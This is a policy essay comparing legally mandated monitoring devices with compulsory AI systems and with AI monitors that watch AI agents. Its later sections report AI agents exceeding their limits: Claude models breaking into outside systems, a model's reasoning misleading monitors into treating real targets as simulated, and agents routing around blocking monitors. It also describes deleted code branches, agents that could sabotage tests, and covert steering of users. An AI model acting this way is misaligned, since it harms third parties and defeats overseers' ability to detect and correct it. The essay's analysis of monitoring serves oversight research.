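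The rules have not yet filled the gap. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June have no item on computer evidence. At that meeting the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also common law, so the same reasoning would probably stop the committee from abolishing it. The committee could still require prosecutors to disclose logs. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

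## Laws that already require an AI or decision system

Few laws yet require anyone to run an AI system, but several governments have come close to requiring it, and two of them have already pulled back. Some measures require monitoring, such as keeping a log inside an AI system or searching private messages. Others require professionals to consult a *decision system*, which is software that recommends what to do.

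| Measure | Who is or was bound | What the system does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logs | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Records the AI system's own operation | Law in force; logging duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US chip location checks | Firms that design or export AI chips | Shows whether a chip has been diverted | Proposed for the year-end defence bill |
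| EU message scanning | Online messaging services | Searches for child abuse material | Proposed; voluntary scanning legal until April 2028 |
| US imaging advice | Doctors with Medicare patients | Rates an order for a scan | Paused, with rules withdrawn, since January 2024 |
| South Korean AI textbooks | Schools | Adapts exercises to each pupil | Optional since August 2025 |
| AI in Chinese courts | Judges | Suggests laws and similar cases | Optional under official guidance of December 2022 |

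### Logs for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. *Article 12* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help both its maker and its user monitor it.

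Whoever controls the logs must keep them. Providers, the Act's term for makers, must keep theirs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

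US trucking firms also keep back-up logs for six months, but an inspector usually checks a driver's last eight days. An AI system's mistakes can take much longer to surface. If hiring software rejects an applicant in January, the firm could lawfully delete her log in July, before she learns in September that the software rejected almost everyone over 50.

The Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. One hiring system might store every score and the facts behind it while another stores only the time of each decision, and both makers could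 claim to comply.

Technical standards were supposed to fill that gap. A company that follows an official EU standard, or *harmonised standard*, is presumed to comply with the law. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

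Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only postponed its excessive demands on high-risk AI systems. The delay will be worthwhile if the remaining standards arrive well before December 2027, but the standards bodies' record makes that doubtful.

These logs record an AI system's activity without using AI to do so, which makes them closer to the crash recorder in a new EU car than to a compulsory AI agent.

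### Location checks on exported chips

The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain, because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted.

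One method, *ping-based location verification*, times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply to a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. Because a slow network can also delay a reply, the method can prove that a chip is close to the server but not that it is far away, and congestion could cause a false alarm. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer in Singapore reply for a chip in Shenzhen.

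Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of location check. Only physical inspections and pings met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, whom Tavenner interviewed, says pings have serious limitations too.

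The bill has become less strict since its introduction in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, when it would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved a substitute by 42 votes to 0. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered a similar text in June for the annual defence bill. It allows a year and, as alternatives to pings, accepts periodic inspections or a trusted company's periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. The statement is close to self-certification, though the company must first show that it keeps continuous control of the chips.

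Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, but the regulations could easily fix the problem.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what it told him.

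Even a perfect location check would show only where an AI chip is, not who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The check would still catch a chip that had been physically moved to China.

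Supporters of the 2025 bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered fears of surveillance by saying that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 text, however, lets the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the information.

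No version had become law by early December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Scanning private messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search users' messages for child sexual abuse material. Opponents called the proposal Chat Control. The orders could have covered *end-to-end encrypted* messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. To search those, a service would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption or after decryption, a method called *client-side scanning*.

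A group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that scanning on people's devices amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, replied that matching images against a database of known ones is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a briefing by the anoni.net community, sets out both positions. The charity's argument supports the matching itself better than it supports installing it on everyone's phone, where a government could later add other material to the database.

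The error rate depends heavily on what the software looks for. Software can match known images with few mistakes, but to find new images or *grooming* (an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes), it has to judge what a picture or conversation means. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and one in a million involves grooming. Software that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise 900 true alerts and about a million false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be true.

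In November 2025 the EU's member governments, in the Council, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who objected that the new version would still reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), drawing on leaked documents, reports that by June 2026 the Council wanted to let services scan everyone, while the European Parliament wanted to oblige them to scan suspects. Parliament's version is the compulsory one, but it would reach far fewer people and, like an ankle monitor, would be imposed for reasons specific to the individual.

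*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that negotiators met for a sixth time on 29 September and again failed to agree on private chats. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), Breyer, who campaigns against scanning, attributed this outcome to public pressure and Parliament's firmness. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known abuse images, new ones and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Parliament would limit searches to known material and particular users, and would require prior approval. A Spanish representative defended the wider scope by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish groups had found on TikTok. The Green group's negotiator doubts that a law allowing mass surveillance would survive in court.

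The negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, services may still choose to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 under a temporary regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026.

### Required advice and the imaging programme

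Under *required advice*, the law makes a person consult a system but leaves the decision to her. Under *required obedience*, she must follow the system's recommendation or face a penalty. An interlock goes further because it leaves the driver no decision to make.

In April 2014 the US Congress made advice compulsory for doctors who order CT, MRI and similar scans for outpatients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The aim was to reduce unnecessary scans. The programme was meant to work like this:

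1. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms and the proposed scan into approved software.
2. The software compared the order with criteria written mainly by medical societies.
3. It reported that the order met the criteria, that it did not, or that no criterion applied.
4. The doctor ordered whatever she thought best.
5. The radiology provider recorded the consultation on its claim for payment. Without that record, Medicare would refuse to pay.

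The software followed published rules and was not AI in the present sense. Peter Hussey and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2015 that, in a pilot Medicare ran before the programme, the software found no relevant criterion for about two-thirds of some 117,000 orders. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from 74 to 81 per cent once doctors saw the advice. This suggests the advice helped a little where it existed, though doctors may also have learned to describe cases so that they passed.

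The law required the ordering doctor to consult the software but misplaced the penalty, since the radiologist who performed the scan would lose the payment if the doctor did not. In 2020, during a trial period without penalties, only about one claim in ten carried enough information to comply. The law also exempted emergencies and some other cases, and Medicare could not reliably tell which claims were covered, so it risked refusing valid ones. The agency that runs Medicare postponed the penalties repeatedly, then paused the programme and withdrew its rules from 1 January 2024, without giving a date for trying again. It said it could find no workable way to meet the statute's requirement to check each consultation through the payment claim.

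The software's advice could also have become compulsory in practice. The law told the agency to identify the doctors whose orders departed most from the criteria, up to 5 per cent of the total, and to require them to get approval before ordering scans. A doctor could have ignored the software on any single order, but doing so habitually would have risked this requirement. The programme stopped before the agency applied the rule.

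### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government planned to make AI textbooks standard in schools. The textbooks tested each pupil's level, adjusted the exercises and showed the teacher how the class was doing. The government introduced them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, starting with four grades.

The mandate was already weakening by then. Parents and teachers objected to more screen time and to the collection of children's data. In December 2024 the opposition-led parliament voted to downgrade the books from official textbooks to supplementary material. The acting president vetoed the change, but the education ministry let schools choose for the first year, and about a third adopted the books. After a change of president, parliament passed the downgrade again in August 2025, so schools now decide whether to use them.

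Pupils and teachers complained of errors, technical faults and extra work. The magazine Rest of World reported in October 2025 that the number of schools using the books had fallen from 4,095 to 2,095 within months. It also quoted a lawmaker who said the AI books had taken 18 months to develop, review and prepare, compared with 33 for printed ones.

The books were rushed, and they lost users as soon as schools were free to drop them. They were in use too briefly for a good test of whether they improved learning. Forcing schools to keep them would have raised usage figures without providing better evidence about learning. Publishers had invested heavily because they expected a guaranteed market, and they went to court over the reversal.

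### Chinese courts and the duty to give reasons

Chinese courts use software that finds relevant laws and similar cases, drafts documents and flags possible errors in judgments. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the country's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, required judges to consult AI on every case and to explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

The court's published guidance, however, does not require judges to consult AI. Under an opinion it issued in December 2022, AI may not replace judges, its output is only a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. Users may decide whether to use the tools and may stop at any time. The newspaper may have described what officials expected before the opinion, or a practice that continued after it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because internal checks on judges are not public.

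A duty to give written reasons for departing from the software's advice is hard to classify. The judge still makes the decision, so formally the software only advises, but agreeing with it takes less work than disagreeing. If the software disagrees with a judge in three of her ten cases a day, and each explanation takes 20 minutes, agreeing every time saves her an hour a day, so she will probably agree when she is unsure.

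The reply is that judges should be able to explain themselves, and that written reasons help an appeal court and show the software's makers where it fails. US federal sentencing also provides some evidence that a duty to explain does not by itself make judges follow a recommendation. Federal judges must calculate a recommended range of prison terms and give written reasons for sentencing outside it. In recent years fewer than half of federal sentences have fallen within the range, though prosecutors requested many of the lower ones.

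The difference probably lies in how the reasons are used. US federal judges are appointed for life, and the Supreme Court has treated the sentencing range as advisory since 2005. A judge whose superiors use her explanations to assess her has much more to fear. Whether the advice is optional in practice therefore depends partly on who reads her reasons and what they can do to her. Requiring judges to give reasons for following the advice as well would remove much of the bias towards agreement, but it would also add paperwork.

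Another test is how often judges depart from the software's advice. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and judges depart from it in 0.5 per cent. Even if every departure corrects a mistake, 90 per cent of the mistakes still become judgments. At that rate, requiring judges to consult the software has almost the same effect as requiring them to follow it.

### Binding rules for advanced AI in late 2026

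The binding rules for developers of advanced AI do not yet require them to use one AI system to monitor another. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. But according to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do. Developers might well use AI monitors to meet their duties, but they are free to choose other means.

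The US government has concentrated on hardware. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on chip sales to foreign data centres, adopted without the usual advance notice and comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licences because of the risk of diversion. Checking ownership addresses the weakness of location checks because it concerns who uses the chip.

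The chip measure proposed for the defence bill leaves room for stronger devices later. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Secretary would review the technology two years after enactment and then annually for three more years, and could require better mechanisms, including ones that prevent unauthorised use. A further clause provides that nothing in the text directs the secretary to require a *kill switch*, which would disable a chip remotely. The clause does not clearly forbid the secretary from requiring one, though a court might read it as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches. Congress could add an explicit ban if it means to rule them out.

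## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

Hardly any law has yet made people run an AI agent, so lawmakers who want evidence about such a law have to reason from the older devices. A critic of compulsory AI agents could argue as follows:

1. Mandated devices share certain features. They measure a proxy, they mostly check people who are breaking no rule, and an agency, employer or supplier controls the records.
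2. Those features caused the devices' problems, such as false alarms, evasion and slow correction.
3. Compulsory AI agents would have the same features.
4. So they will probably have the same problems.

Arguments from precedent are common in AI policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz finds that a precedent can still help despite critics' frequent objection that the two fields differ too much, for example by warning about approaches that failed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cautions that every analogy for AI captures some of its functions and obscures others, so it makes sense to test the comparison with monitoring devices one feature at a time.

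The comparison assumes that monitoring devices and AI agents share certain features, which is only partly true. An ignition interlock measures something close to the danger itself, and new EU cars keep speeding data inside the car. The claim that these features cause the devices' problems is strong for false alerts, because any device produces them when violations are rare. It is weaker for truckers' speeding and for the growth in monitoring's scope.

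Whether compulsory AI agents would share the features depends on who has to run them and whom they watch:

| Feature of older devices | Problem it led to | Person ordered to use an AI assistant | Firm ordered to monitor staff or customers | Developer ordered to monitor its AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of what the device checks is innocent | Mostly false alerts | Shared | Shared | Shared, at far larger volume |
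| A false alert harms a person | Arrests, lost wages | Shared | Shared | Mostly absent |
| The buyer gains from a weak monitor | Falsified truck logs | Absent if a court picks the monitor | Often shared | Shared |
| The people watched do not control the records | Slow correction | Shared | Shared | Absent |
| The people watched have little power to resist | Growth in scope | Shared | Partly shared | Absent |

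The comparison is closest for an individual, such as the man on probation whose assistant reads his messages. A case at an American school shows what can follow a false alert from an AI system. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a Baltimore County high school flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, staff recognised the bag on camera footage and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Four students allege in a lawsuit that at least six police cars came anyway and that officers handcuffed and searched them. An inspector general blamed the school's process for delegating authority and noted that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool. The school was not legally required to use the detector, so the case is evidence about alerts, not compulsion. But it resembles the arrest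 of Cody McCormick in Wisconsin, whom police jailed after finding him at home. A better detector would have avoided the false alert, but it would not have fixed the way the school and the police handled a cancelled one.

Some firms would have more reason than others to want an accurate monitor. A trucking company that had to search its dispatchers' messages for pressure on drivers would gain from a monitor that found none, just as some carriers gain from logs that undercount hours. Its dispatchers could also avoid the monitor by phoning instead of writing. A bank that had to block suspicious transfers would have a stronger incentive for accuracy, because it would lose customers if it stopped honest payments and might have to refund victims if it let fraud through.

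A false alert at an AI developer usually interrupts a program rather than sending someone to jail. But the developer would choose the monitor and might build it, and a strict one would slow its work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, also explains that monitors which block actions generally stop one action at a time, so an AI agent can keep looking for a way round them. A trucker who speeds because he can no longer hide his hours is doing something similar.

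### What changes when the monitor is an AI

An interlock compares one reading with a limit, but an AI monitor often has to judge whether an action is what somebody wanted. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its *auto mode*, a *classifier* (an AI model that allows or blocks actions) decides on commands that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic reports that one of its agents deleted branches of a code project because it had misread an instruction. The deletion would have been correct if an engineer had asked for it, so a monitor cannot judge the command without knowing the request.

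Monitors do better when the law or the firm can state the rule exactly. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that checks an agent's dialogues against fixed rules, such as a requirement to obtain consent. The monitor stopped every violation and raised no alarms on the 50 harmless dialogues in each case study. With so few dialogues, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the perfect detection assumes that software extracts the relevant facts from each dialogue without error. But the result suggests that a legislature should write fixed rules where it can, such as "no payment without recorded consent", and leave as little as possible to the monitor's judgement.

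An AI monitor also changes after it is certified. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A user who had been approving commands herself could find a classifier approving them after a software change, unless she had fixed her own setting. A certificate for last month's version may therefore be weak evidence about this month's. Updates also let a supplier correct a fault in every copy at once, which interlocks do not allow.

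A software monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, whereas an ankle monitor sends an alert when it loses its signal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a settings flag meant for internal use disabled the filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Anthropic's models. The flag also turned off logging, so finding the suspect exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts.

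A regulator could deal with both problems by testing monitors while they are in use. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. They propose similarly planting flaws among an AI agent's actions and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They accept that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

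New uses of an AI monitor need no new equipment. The city in Volokh's example had to buy software before its cameras could search for faces, but the owner of an AI monitor may only have to add a sentence to its instructions. gu-log (2026) describes more than 20 default block rules in Claude Code's auto mode, which users can customise. That flexibility suits a software company, but a probation office could use it to make an assistant ordered to look for signs of drinking also look for drug references or the names of a man's friends.

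A ban on storing data would limit such growth but would also make an AI monitor's mistakes harder to correct, because a person flagged by an alert needs the messages and the monitor's reasoning to contest it. A legislature would have to let the monitor keep this material until the appeal deadline has passed and forbid its use for anything else, which is a weaker protection than a ban.

A monitored AI may behave differently once it recognises a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an AI than for a breath tester. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws partly on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to monitor.

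### Could an AI monitor err less than a sensor?

The best reply to the argument from precedent is that crude sensors caused many of the recorded problems. McCormick's ankle monitor registered only a lost signal. An AI monitor could have considered that signal alongside the device's repair history, the poor reception at his grandmother's house and his usual movements. It could also have given reasons for its alert and reconsidered when he explained. A monitor that did this would raise fewer false alarms than a single sensor and correct the rest sooner.

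Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this. According to gu-log, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real actions. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of them. Adding a second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

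More capable monitors also seem to make better judgements. *Hacking or Just Failing* (2026) tested whether three AI models could tell an agent that cheated on a task from one that honestly failed. The most capable model, which could do the task itself in nine attempts out of ten, did this better than two smaller models, one of which could do the task in two attempts out of ten and the other in none. Three models are too few to show that capability made the difference. The paper's main criterion for success also allowed false alarms on up to 20 per cent of honest failures, which is far too many for a court.

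People are a poor standard of comparison. hyrax.dev reports an experiment in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while a classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate did not fall.

Harder tests give worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises a stress test of auto mode on 128 variations of four routine tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, tested how well monitors detect cheating and deliberate underperformance.

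| Test | What the monitor had to detect | Share detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* | Breaches of exact rules | All | None in 50 dialogues per case study |
| Auto mode, as gu-log reports | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, as hyrax.dev reports | 1,053 dangerous commands | 89% | Not given |
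| Auto mode stress test, as besthub.dev reports | 142 harmful actions in ambiguous tasks | 19% | 19.8% |
| METR | Cheating and deliberate underperformance | About 80–90% for the best monitors | Fixed at 5% |

Auto mode's detection rates in the three tests were 89, 83 and 19 per cent. The lowest came from the stress test, which varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. More than a third of the actions in that test never reached the system's last stage of checking. The low score does not represent ordinary use, but a monitor imposed by law would have to handle many ambiguous cases. An interlock that scored 89 per cent in one laboratory and 19 in another would not be approved. METR concluded that monitors can be useful where people have time to review some false alarms, but that they have significant room for improvement where people do not.

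An AI monitor can also give misleading reasons. During security exercises in 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems after a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught them. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught them in this check. But monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated. The ability to weigh context, which should reduce false alarms, also allowed the watched model's account to mislead the monitor.

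Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The reasons a monitor gives for an alert call for similar caution, because they may not be what caused it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do* (2026) reports that tying a monitor's report to evidence of the agent's actions generally improved detection and reduced false alarms, though some monitors still raised unnecessary ones. Its test used 50 harmless samples per benchmark, too few to measure a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent.

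An appeal to the monitor that raised the alert could correct a simple mistake, such as a misread message. But a man on probation would still need a person, or at least a separate system, with access to the evidence and the power to cancel a warrant.

### Ten million actions a day

If an AI developer's monitor checks 10 million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 833 hours, the work of 104 people on eight-hour shifts. At the 0.4 per cent that Anthropic measured for auto mode, there would be about 40,000 false alerts and 3,333 hours of review a day. At METR's 5 per cent, there would be about 500,000 false alerts.

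If ten of the day's actions are dangerous and the monitor catches nine, a reviewer who reads 96 alerts per shift would see a true alert about once every 12 shifts. Based on the hyrax.dev figures, she would probably be approving almost everything long before she saw one.

Anthropic's real numbers are of similar size. Pistillo and colleagues report that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50. Reading every flagged transcript for five minutes would take more than 200 full-time staff. AI systems first filter and summarise the flags, and Anthropic has said that it did not test the summarising and human-review steps extensively. So outsiders cannot tell how many serious cases are among the flagged transcripts that people don't read.

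A second AI filter could reduce the number of alerts people have to review. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the 10,000 false alerts, reviewing the rest would take only about eight hours a day. But it would also dismiss some true alerts, and a filter built from the same model as the first might make the same mistakes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a more cautious method that ranks alarms so that people check the likely errors first, and leaves the monitor's original decision in force. This would help a wrongly accused person, whose case would be among the first reviewed.

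AI can also carry out searches that are too large for people to do. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged. People spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 767,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

### The case for compelling AI developers

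People who want to compel AI developers to monitor their systems start from how severe the harm could be. Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies are delegating more and more of their research to AI agents, though they cannot yet guarantee that these agents pursue the intended goals. An agent with the wrong goals could influence the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch it. The company decides how much of this risk to take, even though the public may suffer the consequences.

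They also argue that competition discourages careful oversight. Once AI agents do most of the work, every remaining human check slows the whole process. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps its checks while rivals drop theirs could fall behind permanently.

Companies also decide for themselves what to disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate interest, but a regulator could see the evidence in confidence. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that one break-in had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the company had started looking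 only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found a break-in from January 2026 that it had missed until August.

Developers reply that they already monitor their agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how well the company oversees its agents, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. A developer also suffers if its agent destroys its data or attacks a stranger, so it has some incentive to monitor. But a company weighs mainly its own losses, and like a trucking firm with tired drivers, it will tend to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

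Pistillo and colleagues ask for a minimum standard of transparency, with independent examination of what companies report. A duty to run a monitor rests on the same premises but goes further. It would have the same problem as self-certified truck logs, because the developer would be choosing a device that can slow it down. Counting the planted flaws that get through would help, since it measures what the monitor catches and not just whether a company has installed one. Response time also matters. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours.

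### The case against compelling individuals

The objections to making individuals run an AI agent concern privacy, dependence and judgement. An interlock measures the alcohol in a driver's breath, but an assistant that reads a man's messages collects information about his health, politics and marriage. It also collects information about everyone who writes to him, though no court has ordered those people to do anything.

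People who must run an AI assistant under a court order or go to jail depend on its supplier, as ignition interlock users found when Intoxalock's systems went down. They also cannot drop a bad product, whereas South Korean schools quickly gave up AI textbooks once they could choose.

People's judgement may suffer if they come to rely on advice they would otherwise have questioned. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the critical thinking that people need to oversee them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. If a court-ordered assistant had similar influence, whoever wrote its instructions would be making many of the wearer's decisions. Neither group studied people under court orders, so this is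 an extrapolation. But such people would have more reason than most to follow the advice, since ignoring it might count against them.

Supporters can answer that some people would gladly accept an assistant instead of a jail cell, and that an AI might give better advice than an overworked probation officer. Like the consent argument for ankle monitors, this answer applies only to people who would otherwise have gone to jail. The objections are much weaker against a device like the interlock, which measures one thing for a limited time after a conviction.

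### Holding both positions

AI monitors can be good enough to watch AI agents but too unreliable to watch people, because errors about people can do much more harm. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of 10 million agent actions in a day, and each block delays an agent by ten seconds, the developer loses about 111 hours of machine time, spread over thousands of agents. If the same monitor made 10 million daily checks on people, it would raise 40,000 false alerts a day, and some could end in a lost job or a night in jail. Missed violations matter too, but a monitor that catches 80 per cent of an AI agent's dangerous actions is much better than none, provided nobody treats it as the only safeguard.

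The reasons for compulsion also apply more strongly to developers than to individuals. A developer creates the risk, profits from it and can pay for the monitoring. As a company, it has trade secrets but no private life. Most individuals have done nothing to justify a monitor, and any one of them could do much less harm. A person can therefore consistently accept a mandate for developers and reject one for individuals. Someone who doubts that AI agents could cause severe harm, or who trusts developers to police themselves, can reasonably reject both.

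The worry about judgement also applies to the developer, because the engineers who review alerts can lose their skills and attention. This is a reason to test the reviewers as well as the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind.

The privacy objection also applies again if a developer's monitor reads more than it needs. An agent that books flights or answers email handles its customers' data, so the monitor's logs will contain some of it. A law could limit the monitor to the agent's own actions, such as commands, payments and messages sent, and forbid using it to look for customers' offences. Without those limits, a law requiring developers to monitor their agents would in effect require them to monitor the public too.

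Firms legally required to monitor their staff or customers would fall between the two cases. A mandate that holds a bank customer's payment for an hour until she confirms it by phone could be reasonable, because she loses little. A dispatcher who loses his job because software misread a joke is harmed far more, and he has no more control over the monitor than a man on probation has.
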